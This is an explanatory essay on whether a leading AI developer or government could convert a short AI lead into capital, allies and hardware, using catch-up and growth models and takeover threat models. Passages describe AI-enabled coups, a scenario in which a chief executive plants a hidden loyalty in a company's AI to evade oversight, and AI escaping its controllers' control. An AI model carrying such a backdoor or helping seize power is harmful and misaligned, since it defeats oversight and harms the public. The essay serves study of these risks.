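# Can an AI leader turn its lead into money, allies and hardware before rivals catch up?

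## What bootstrapping is and which times matter

The most capable AI systems come from a handful of developers, mostly American and Chinese, and each new system overtakes the last within months. Some people who study AI risk worry that whoever holds the best one could use it to gain political or military control of a country or, in the extreme case, the whole world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system is software running on chips in a data centre. It can plan an election campaign, find a flaw in a bank's network or design a drone, but someone still has to pay for the drones, a factory has to make them, and the people who run ports, police forces and courts have to cooperate or at least stand aside.

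Bootstrapping means using superior AI to acquire the assets its controller lacks, chiefly money, allies and hardware. These take time to acquire, and rivals keep improving their own AI in the meantime. Whether bootstrapping can work therefore depends largely on whether the leader can acquire them before rivals catch up.

### A company without an army, a government with one

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, names three developments that would make it easier for a few people to seize a state. Leaders could staff an army or a civil service with AI that obeys only them. Developers could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into AI that other institutions then adopt. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The first two matter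 most where institutions have already handed a lot of work to AI. Exclusive access is dangerous even where they have not, but its holder then starts with very capable AI and has to bootstrap the rest, including money, allies and hardware.

Forethought expects exclusive access to arise both between developers and within them. Training costs are rising to a level few developers can afford, the first project with AI that does AI research could pull far ahead of the others, and a government might merge all the projects into one. Within a developer, safety and security are defensible reasons to withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public and later from most staff, while AI replaces the researchers who used to need them. The chief executive would probably keep access throughout. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same AI, the various powers in a country could still hold each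 other in check.

A company with the best model has exclusive access to it by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in the development process to get it, as Tom Davidson, who worked on the Forethought report, observed in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). The company also has revenue, investors and some chips. But it has no soldiers or legal authority, and it depends on other people's factories for any machine outside its data centres.

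A government has the army, the police, tax revenue and the right to give orders, but it lacks the AI model and often the engineers and data centres to run it. It may also lack obedience. Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. For a head of state planning to break the law, the scarce asset is therefore either willing people or machines to replace them. Davidson adds that a government with its own AI in its military robots is hard to dislodge, because outsiders cannot load a different AI onto hardware the government controls. Holding office gives a similar advantage, because a rival's AI may give better advice than the minister's but has no authority to issue orders.

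How much each actor needs depends on its goal. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, but dominating the world economy takes much more.

### Raw lead, catch-up time, payoff time

The raw lead is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. If the follower's best model in December matches the leader's best model from June, the raw lead is six months.

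Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. It equals the raw lead if the leader keeps moving and the follower keeps pace behind it, but the two differ if the leader stops. A follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of capabilities from leader to followers by publication, copying, sale, staff moves or theft. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, assumes that the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month and that diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. Once the leader has halted, diffusion therefore contributes less as the gap narrows, and the follower must close the last of it almost entirely through its own research.

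The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group in August 2026, puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American developers halted. Gan draws on these estimates, using six months for the lead and twelve for the catch-up time, and calculates that about 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion for both to hold. The 81% figure is only as reliable as those two inputs, which are guesses.

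The distinction matters for bootstrapping because chips used to seek trading profits or run a propaganda campaign are not training the next model. A leader that diverts enough chips comes to resemble Gan's halted leader, giving the follower less to copy but more time to catch up. Theft would change both numbers. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against foreign states, and that China might therefore obtain superhuman AI right after they do.

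Payoff time runs from the start of a bootstrapping effort until the asset gives its holder power that survives the loss of the AI lead. A signed order for a chip plant or a half-built drone factory does not yet give its holder that power. Surviving the loss of the lead is the hardest condition to meet, since a senator who sides with a company because its AI is useful may reconsider once a competitor's AI is just as useful.

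### The basic test

Bootstrapping works if the payoff time is shorter than the period in which rivals can neither match the leader's AI nor block the route.

Suppose the leader has six months before rivals catch up. A project that takes three months to produce results will finish with three months to spare if it starts immediately. If the leader first spends four months testing the model and arguing about what it is good for, the same project will finish a month late.

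If the leader is six months ahead and starts a three-year project, a rival will have AI as good as the AI that launched it for the last thirty months. Suppose the project is a factory, and that rival begins an identical one on the day it catches up. The leader's factory opens in month 36 and the rival's in month 42, so the leader has turned a six-month lead in AI into a six-month lead in factories. That may be worth having, but it is far from control, and during those thirty months rivals can outbid the leader for machine tools, lobby against it, or start on a better design.

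"Match" is ambiguous, because rivals can reach the leader's earlier level without reaching its current one. A leader that keeps improving may still be six months ahead in month 36. Some routes, such as trading or hacking, only require AI that is better than the opponent's at each moment, so they remain available as long as the leader stays ahead. A route that requires an ability no rival has stops working when the first rival gains that ability, however much the leader has improved since.

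Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies a version of the test to a single company, in what it calls a "race against time". The company has a monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, meaning factories, machines and robots. It then has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To overtake that, the company must double its stock every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that the doubling time just after AGI, AI that can do roughly any work a person can, is about a year. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world didn't grow, so extending the monopoly from nine months to eighteen would make little difference.

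A later note in the same piece puts the odds somewhat higher, because the company might first go through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. The company would then have much better AI to design its factories. This argument concerns the payoff time and doesn't change the test.

### What the simple comparison leaves out

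An asset bought with a temporary lead may outlast it, so the lead has to hold only until the purchase is complete and secure. Chips, for example, keep working after the lead is gone. Forethought lists buying more chips as one way for a front-runner to extend its position, along with lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging them. In its most extreme case, a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the sun's energy would still hold it after everyone else had caught up technically.

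Most owners, however, keep their property only as long as a state lets them. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project (October 2025), the US president shuts down the lagging American AI projects and gives their chips to the leader. The president does this under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. This helps the scheming chief executive, but a president could just as easily use the same law against him.

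A rival can also block a route with weaker AI or none, using a court order, a cancelled contract or police at the data centre. In the same scenario, the government sets up an oversight committee and removes the chief executive's special access, and his plan survives only because he has already planted a hidden loyalty in the company's AI. Davidson doubts that this would be easy to get away with. The company would have to hide what it had done from tests that nobody has invented yet, and military contractors might spot obvious flaws in a weapon's design using human reviewers or less powerful AI. The Trump administration's concerns about Anthropic's models, mentioned in Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), suggest that governments do care in practice.

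Blocking a bootstrapping effort depends on someone noticing it in time. Gan divides the time it takes to respond to a secret advance into a detection delay and an implementation delay. A secret bootstrapping effort likewise has until its opponents have both found it and acted. Raising a private army today is slow and visible enough that others would shut it down early. Forethought fears that automated design and manufacturing would speed up the work and remove the employees who might talk. If that is right, AI both shortens the payoff time and lengthens the detection delay.

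The remaining complication is compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. A rival with the same model but far fewer chips does not have comparable AI in use. A follower that steals the leader's model, or downloads an equally good one, but has a twentieth of the leader's chips can run only one copy for every twenty the leader runs. On work that splits into many separate jobs, such as searching software for flaws or writing individually to ten million voters, the follower needs nearly three weeks to do what the leader does in a day. On a problem that needs a single good answer, the two are about even. A shortage of chips therefore probably hurts a rival that wants to copy the leader's campaign more than one that only wants to expose it.

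The differences in compute can be large. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that AI strength depends on the compute concentrated in a single project. It estimated that, at the time of writing, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. Compute also affects how long a lead lasts. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader but keeps it six months behind, its catch-up time drops from 12 months to 4.4, even without diffusion. Likewise, the government in the running example gains little from seizing a file of model parameters unless it also takes the data centres or already has its own.

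### The nearest rival sets the limit

The company's rivals include other laboratories with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, if at all. Foreign developers are rivals too, and concern about them led Anthropic to publish a paper in May 2026 urging democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Governments are potential rivals, whether or not they have good AI of their own, and so is anyone with enough chips to run a good open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download. Many of these players are close together on test scores. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, gave the best American model a 2.7% margin over the best Chinese one, though a percentage on a test does not convert directly into months.

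A single competitor can end an exclusive position, as happened in the spring of 2026. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in early April and restricted it to a small group. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post from the following month, treated this as a current example of what Forethought calls exclusive access, and expected the ability to spread to competitors and eventually to open models. One competitor already had it. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that by 13 May British government testers had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable at finding security flaws, and GPT-5.5 was on general sale. Anthropic did keep some edge, since AISI, the institute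 that ran those tests, later saw a newer version of Mythos complete a simulated attack that no model had finished before. Still, anyone whose plan depended on being the only one with that kind of hacking ability had about six weeks from the announcement, plus however long Anthropic had used the model in private.

An American AI company's nearest rival is usually another American AI company, which may be only weeks behind. If the US government merged its domestic laboratories into one project, its nearest rival would be China, which the AI Futures Project estimates is four to eight months behind. To get that longer lead, the government would first have to bring the laboratories under its control, which would take time and require allies.

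## Arguments about whether a short lead is enough

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a project as having a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project can have such an advantage without ever using it. Every kind of advantage counts, including money, allies and hardware as well as AI.

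Bostrom thought a lot depended on how fast AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. He was unsure, but thought a transition of days or weeks plausible, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) notes. If the transition takes two weeks, a rival six months behind won't have started it when the leader finishes. If it takes five years, the rival will start while the leader still has four and a half years to go, and the two may be able to hold each other in check. Bostrom also tabulated the gaps between first and second place in past technology races to judge how far behind a rival was likely to be.

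### Decades of progress in a few months

Many people who expected gradual progress concluded that nobody would get far enough ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, disagreed in 2019. He started from a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many competing projects and no sudden jump. Kokotajlo thought that for much of the industrial era, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them, and gave the example of 1939 Germany in the world of 1910. If technology moves ten times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it moves a hundred times faster, a lead of a little under four months should be.

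One critic thought that 1939 Germany would have lost because the industry of 1910 couldn't supply enough fuel, steel and munitions for its tanks, and they would have run out partway across Europe. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have taken western Europe first, or spent a year or two reorganising its economy. An AI company has a similar difficulty, since a brilliant drone design has limited use while its suppliers make only today's motors and batteries.

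Another critic pointed out that the 30-year figure was for large countries. A project spending a billion dollars a year was about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would need some seventeen doublings to match it. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up, but he didn't think a company could do the same. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo answered that he had imagined a corporation taking over the US government, not fighting it. It would do so through lobbying and activism, using better technology and perhaps some skulduggery. That would spare the company sixteen or seventeen doublings, but it would depend on winning allies.

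Kokotajlo's leader hoards ideas to stay ahead for years. It can use the ideas others publish as well as its own secret ones, so it can have more ideas available than any rival even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

Critics objected that a project that hoards its technology still has to pay for chips and staff. A project that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more research, while one that sells nothing falls behind. The hoarder also has to buy much of the technology it needs from others, because they sell it rather than publish it. Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies had funded loss-making AI laboratories for years. DeepMind, for example, was then losing about a billion dollars a year. A hoarder could buy what it needed with its backers' money, provided the race was short.

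This reply is weaker in the boom he was describing. If the economy is growing many times faster than today, an investor who can afford the leading project one year may be far too poor to afford it three years later. Kokotajlo granted much of this, but thought a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project. A company can also sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Developers of closed models now do much the same, so the choice between revenue and secrecy is less stark than it looked in 2019.

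Kokotajlo himself found a worse problem that the critics had missed. He had been measuring leads in both ideas and months without keeping the two apart. If rivals discover 10 ideas a month and the leader has 120 that they lack, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the rivals will need only about five weeks to find those 120, and the leader would need 1,200 to remain a year ahead. Acceleration therefore shortens the lead the project has in the same proportion as the lead that conquest requires. A project that enters the boom with a year's worth of ideas that rivals lack still has only a year's worth, measured at the old pace of discovery, and it was supposed to need thirty years' worth.

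If every project keeps its research to itself, the leader's lead in time doesn't grow. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating down a slip road, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they still reach the motorway three seconds apart. If most progress comes from public research instead, it pushes both cars along equally, and the time between them shrinks. He concluded that this kind of advantage was unlikely where progress was widely spread, but still possible if a single company did around 30% of the strategically important research.

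There is another reason to doubt that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as technology speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that faster technology doesn't make people think, learn or negotiate faster, and that many institutions keep to fixed schedules. A hundredfold acceleration might turn years of weapons research into weeks, but the next election would still happen on schedule. Routes that depend on allies therefore gain the least from acceleration. However, the courts and legislatures that might stop the leader are just as slow.

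### When AI does the research

A software intelligence explosion could leave one company doing far more than 30% of the research. AI companies are starting to pursue the process behind it, recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there is still no clear framework for predicting how that would turn out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows that recursive self-improvement could also matter a great deal without being explosive.

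Davidson and Houlden have tried to put numbers on it. They begin at the point where a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. These improve the software, the better software does more research, and the loop continues on a fixed number of chips. At the outset, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster than it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Whether it then speeds up further depends on r, the returns to software research:

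next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The value of p is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work and the more progress depends on chips rather than thought. If r is 2 and p is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes 16% less time than the one before. If r is 0.5 and p is unchanged, each doubling takes 41% longer and the explosion gradually ends. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

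Several things would slow or stop a software explosion. The easy improvements get made first. Testing new ideas takes chips, and in this model the number of chips never grows. Software efficiency also presumably has a limit, which Davidson and Houlden guess is 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the starting point, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new AI is safe or legal. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from better data, plus a few innovations that pay off mainly in very large training runs. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips would find it harder to keep making such gains, though Epoch AI still regards a software explosion as plausible.

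With all this included, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. They also give about a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months. Roughly three years of progress separated GPT-2, which wrote fluent text that made little sense, from the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and put little faith in the exact figures.

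Suppose the leader's explosion begins in January and produces as much progress as three years at the old pace, spread evenly over twelve months. A rival six months behind starts its own explosion in July, when the leader is already ahead by a year and a half of progress at the old pace. If the rival follows the same path, it stays six months behind in calendar time. The gap in capability remains wide while the leader keeps advancing rapidly, and closes within six months of the leader running out of improvements. The explosion therefore gives the leader much better AI to use during its six-month lead, but doesn't make that lead any longer. A rival with fewer chips would be slower, and one that stole the leader's model would be faster.

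In the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, because months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. He thought the first such systems might give a decisive advantage even before they were widely deployed, by disabling an enemy's forces through hacking or by guiding fairly small swarms of drones. He compared the effect of a one-to-three-year lead to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology won the ground war in 100 hours.

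The comparison leaves out the time needed to turn a lead in AI into working weapons. The coalition had already built its guided bombs and tank sights and trained people to use them, whereas a company that has just built superintelligent AI has, at best, designs. Hacking avoids this delay because the leader already owns the computers it needs and the victim already depends on the ones it would attack, but drones avoid it only if somebody has already built them. Aschenbrenner also expects China to be able to steal the key American advances, or the finished AI itself, unless security at the laboratories improves very soon.

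*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls his view the dominance doctrine. Its adherents believe that once AI does most AI research, any gap can only widen, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Kokotajlo's cars are a good reply, since a leader's advantage in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same. The paper also quotes Anthropic's prediction to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. Within about six weeks, OpenAI matched Claude Mythos at finding security flaws, which is some evidence against that prediction, although most of those later cycles are still to come.

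### One company against the world economy

Davidson, who devised the "race against time" for Forethought, says it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company with a monopoly on frontier AI could reach Bostrom's bar simply by growing. The company couldn't just buy the machines it needs. Even if it spent $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, it would take four centuries to match the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Its machines would therefore have to build more machines.

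A stock that starts at K and doubles every T months is worth K × 2^(t/T) after t months. The table shows how much depends on the doubling time, from Davidson's estimate of one year to the one month that the company needs. The rest of the world is held at $400 trillion. "Accelerating" means the growth rate doubles every time the stock doubles three times.

| Starting capital | Doubling time | Monopoly lasts | Capital when it ends | Time to pass $400 trillion |
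|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 year | 9 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| $1 trillion | 3 months | 9 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| $1 trillion | 1 month | 9 months | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| $1 trillion | 2.4 months, accelerating | 9 months | just over $400 trillion | 9 months |
| $250 billion | 1 month | 6 months | $16 trillion | 10.6 months |
| $250 billion | 1 month, accelerating | 6 months | over $400 trillion | 4 months |

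Assuming that everyone else's capital stays fixed makes the company's position look better than it is. If their capital grows by 3% a year, the 8.6 years in the first row become 9. If rivals use somewhat older AI to double their capital every two years, catching up takes more than 17 years. Once they have equally good AI and can also double their capital every year, the company never catches up and stays at about 0.4% of what the others own, which is its share when the nine months run out.

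The company may do even worse than that. In the discussion beneath the Forethought piece, Davidson explains that manufacturers learn by making things. The rest of the world has far more factories, so once it gets the same AI, it will build more in its next doubling than the company has ever built, and learn more too. It would then have better machines as well as more of them. The company therefore has to overtake the rest of the world before its monopoly ends.

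Davidson raised his estimate of the company's odds after a commenter asked why the calculation used the doubling time just after AGI. He now thinks the calculation should start when the software intelligence explosion fizzles out, because the company's AI lead is still growing until then. The company will also have had longer to experiment with robots by then. It could then learn from many successive generations of robots while the rest of the world goes through a single large one.

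In the version Davidson now finds most plausible, the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots whose number doubles in about a month at first and then faster. The last two rows of the table show that the outcome depends mostly on this acceleration. If the doubling time stays at one month, the company ends up with 4% of what the others own, but if it shrinks, the company passes them with two months to spare. Davidson would still bet against the company, though he considers its chances better than he first did. Nobody has yet built robots that can copy themselves in a month.

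The arithmetic also depends on suppliers cooperating. ASML, a Dutch firm, has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson notes that it could hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-placed AI company instead. Kokotajlo doubts that it would hold out for long, because the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson replies that the important knowledge is on offline machines and in people's heads, and that starting again from ASML's suppliers would take many months. If the lead is six months, ASML's belief that the second-placed company will catch up is enough to hurt the leader.

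Governments are the other obstacle. Davidson expects the company to need to lobby heavily throughout, since it would be building industrial power that it could turn to military use. Any government that noticed would have very strong reasons to step in.

### Countries, trade and copying

A country starts with far more capital than a company, and it has its own police. For countries, Davidson argues that AGI may make growth speed up as economies get larger, because output can be spent on more AI and robots, which produce more output. He uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If two economies of sizes 2 and 1 begin by growing at 2% and 1% a year, the larger is six times the size of the smaller after 40 years and about fifty times after 49. If both instead grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would still be twice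 the size of the smaller.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries trade with each other, their combined economy is larger and would pull away. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull ahead. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs, but a country growing that fast might make up the loss quickly.

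The objection that worries Davidson most is diffusion. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and the leading country finds it hard to stop them because its own companies want to sell. American firms would supply the AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. A German manufacturer would pay well for AI that showed it how to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax them and competitors could take them apart. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if an alliance of democracies wanted to outgrow authoritarian states.

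A single company can avoid part of this problem. Its managers can turn down any deal that would help others catch up, and if it has a monopoly, no domestic competitors are rushing to sell the same technology. Davidson therefore expects less diffusion from a company than from a country. But only a government can stop other people's exports or keep its own officials from interfering, and a company that refuses too many deals loses the money it needs for machines. The best-placed actor would probably be a company backed by the state, and Kokotajlo's scenarios often assume roughly that arrangement.

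Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how fast followers could copy the leader. Kokotajlo argues that people leak, spy and dismantle products at human speed. If the leading country progresses 100 times faster than today, foreign engineers will still need months to work out how a new machine functions, and by then it will be obsolete. He adds that spying will get harder, because soon no human will know the secrets. Davidson answers that followers will have AI as well, and that AI which speeds up invention a hundredfold should speed up copying about as much, since someone copying a product starts with more clues than its inventor did.

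Much of this disagreement is about how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo expects a very fast software explosion, in which AI six months behind the leader's might do research about 100 times more slowly. Davidson concedes that Germany might then fail to keep up using Chinese AI. Kokotajlo's argument is much weaker if the explosion is less extreme, or if American firms sell Germany their best models. Davidson also expects the software explosion to end well before the new factories have spread, so followers would have years to copy the factories with the help of good AI. Kokotajlo thinks the software explosion and the factory boom would overlap. Modellers at RAND, an American research institute, likewise find that economic gaps between AI blocs become irreversible under some conditions and close under others.

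Even a country whose economy outgrew all others might not dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the US economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet America can't impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. Aschenbrenner believes a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. If he is wrong, economic growth alone falls well short of Bostrom's definition.

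### If no single step is decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether there is any particular level of AI capability that lets its owner dominate the world. People who want to win a race to AGI seem to assume that whoever first reaches some level N can dominate everyone still at N − 1. But AI at level 30 might overwhelm AI at level 15 without any single level making the difference. The leader would then have to be far ahead, and reaching a level a few months before rivals would achieve little.

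How well this objection holds up depends on the speed of the explosion. If one level is two months of AI progress at the recent pace, fifteen levels are two and a half years' worth, and a leader with a six-month lead is only three levels ahead. If the leader's AI then makes three years of progress in a year, it will be nine levels ahead when its rival's AI starts to speed up in the same way, which is still too few. At ten years of progress in a year, it will be thirty levels ahead. So the objection holds in the kind of explosion that Davidson and Houlden think more likely than not, but fails in the faster kind, to which they give about a 20% chance. The size of a level is arbitrary here, and nobody knows whether a decisive lead is five levels, fifteen or fifty.

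Gradual progress in AI can also produce sudden changes in what its owner can do. A break-in to a computer network either succeeds or fails, and a candidate with 50.1% of the vote wins the whole office. A slightly more capable AI could decide such a contest. But the rival reaches the same capability a few months later, so the winner needs to have gained something by then that it can keep. An elected office lasts at least until the next election, but access to a network often doesn't last because the victim can repair the flaw.

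Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals might act against the leader. They put today's AI companies at security level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can withstand the most capable states, so state spies can probably steal the companies' models. A frightened government might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Kokotajlo expects that a leader with superintelligent AI would also try to sabotage its rivals, perhaps by persuading the government to merge everyone's chips into one national project managed by the leader. Davidson considers this Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because if the leader can keep others from developing comparable AI for years, ASML has no other company with such AI to wait for, and even slow-growing factories may have time to pay off.

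A very fast explosion could also make the leader lose control of its AI. A person or government must stay in control of the AI to hold a decisive advantage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid, careless progress makes losing control more likely. A company that gets thirty levels ahead in six months has less time to check whether its AI still follows instructions than one that advances more slowly.

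## Mathematical models of leads that fade or grow

Whether a leader can benefit from a short lead depends on how fast the lead shrinks, and most estimates of that speed rest on analogies and a few guessed numbers. In 2026 two economists tried to model the process with equations. Gan models a follower that learns from the leader, which tends to close the gap. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2026), models two rival economies in which a gap can also widen by itself.

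### How copying slows down

Gan's assumptions about the follower fit in one line, in which a is what its own research adds each month, G is the remaining gap and δ is the share of that gap it copies each month:

follower's progress per month = a + δG

A developer far behind can copy dozens of methods that the leader has shown to work, but copying slows as it catches up because it already knows most of them.

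Suppose the leader stops improving when it is 100 points ahead, on any scale of capability. Each month the follower closes 13.3% of the remaining gap by copying and gains another 3.4 points through its own work. It starts by gaining 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that pace. But it slows down as there is less left to copy. The gap is still 59 points after three months and 31 after six, when the follower is gaining only 7.5 points a month. Closing the last 31 points takes another six months.

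Solving the equation for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

Here u compares copying with the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. In the example it is 3.9. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the raw lead was G/(a + δG), and dividing one by the other gives

catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

As u approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, so a follower that copies nothing and is six months behind needs six months to catch a halted leader. The ratio rises without limit as copying accounts for more of the follower's progress. If a follower is six months behind but would need a year to catch a halted leader, the model implies that about 80% of its progress comes from copying. With the same one-year catch-up time, the share is 94% for a raw lead of four months and 58% for a raw lead of eight months.

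### Where the twelve months come from

Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from the AI Futures Project and used them as inputs to the model rather than deriving them from it. The AI Futures Project showed no calculation for either figure and had spent only most of a week on its proposals. It expects China to need longer than the raw lead because Chinese developers get much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

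The formula above also assumes that research runs at a constant speed. For the main results, Gan instead simulates a period of accelerating research, which begins when AI can do all of a developer's machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader finishes this period in 18 months, another figure taken from the AI Futures Project, which gave it only as an example. Compute doubles every six months, and the same amount of compute produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning.

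Gan then chose the copying rate and the follower's own speed so that a follower six months behind would catch a halted leader in twelve months. The follower therefore copies 10.6% of the gap each month. This implies an 81% share of initial progress, close to the 80% from the constant-speed formula. Stretching the period to 36 months hardly changes either figure. This is reassuring about the algebra but is not evidence about China, because both versions keep the six and twelve months fixed. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do.

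The fit has an odd consequence. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, and on that assumption the follower's own research is worth what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. By the estimates in *Why America Wins*, DeepSeek had a tenth to a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Gan also ran the model with followers that have more compute and copy less, all of them starting six months behind:

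| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from copying | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| about 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| about 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | none | 6.0 months |
| 100% | none | 4.4 months |

A follower with a tenth to a fifth of the leader's compute would need about eight months rather than twelve. This suggests that the twelve-month figure overstates the follower's delay, but doesn't refute it, because total chips are only a rough guide to research compute. The rival with equal compute catches up fastest because the leader did those six months of work with fewer chips than either has now.

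For the same reason, a lead loses value over time even if the gap in capability stays the same. When both sides in the model stop research but keep buying chips, the original follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A leader therefore can't tell how much time it has from the capability gap alone.

If secrecy halves the copying rate, the catch-up time rises only from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The mathematical model assumes that copying closes a steady share of the gap each month, which doesn't fit some kinds of copying. A follower that steals the leader's AI model closes the whole gap at once, while one that can't see anything of that model may learn nothing from it for months. The mathematical model also includes only one follower, whereas a real leader has several and has to worry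 about the fastest.

### The price of using chips for something else

The same model gives a rough price for moving chips from research to bootstrapping. In Gan's baseline, the leader puts 50% of its compute into making its AI more capable and 5% into safety research, and uses the other 45% to serve customers. The pace of capability research follows a square root:

pace of research = productivity of current AI × √(research compute)

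If the leader moves half of its research compute to bootstrapping, the pace drops to √0.5, or about 71%, of what it was. Moving three quarters would halve the pace. Since compute doubles every six months, giving up half leaves the leader with as much research compute as it had six months earlier, and the 18-month period would take about 22 months.

Gan calculated what happens when a leader cuts its research for reasons other than bootstrapping, such as regulation, while the follower continues at full speed. The times in the middle column for 5% and 2.5% follow from the equation above.

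| Leader's compute spent on capability research | Time to complete the period | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 9.9 months |
| 5% | about 33 months | 4.5 months |
| 2.5% | about 38 months | 2.9 months |
| 0.85% | 47 months | almost none |

A leader that diverts nine tenths of its research compute still stays ahead throughout. The follower can't overtake it by copying, because copying stops when the gap reaches zero, and the follower's own research is slower than the leader's remaining research. However, the leader's safety margin shrinks from ten months to four and a half. That is enough for a trading operation that only needs better AI than its competitors have, but not for a plan that needs eight months without a rival.

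The leader could instead use the chips that now serve its customers. Research would continue at full speed, but the company would lose revenue, which makes little sense if it is short of money, unless the new use earns more. Selling access to the AI avoids this problem because those chips are already used for that.

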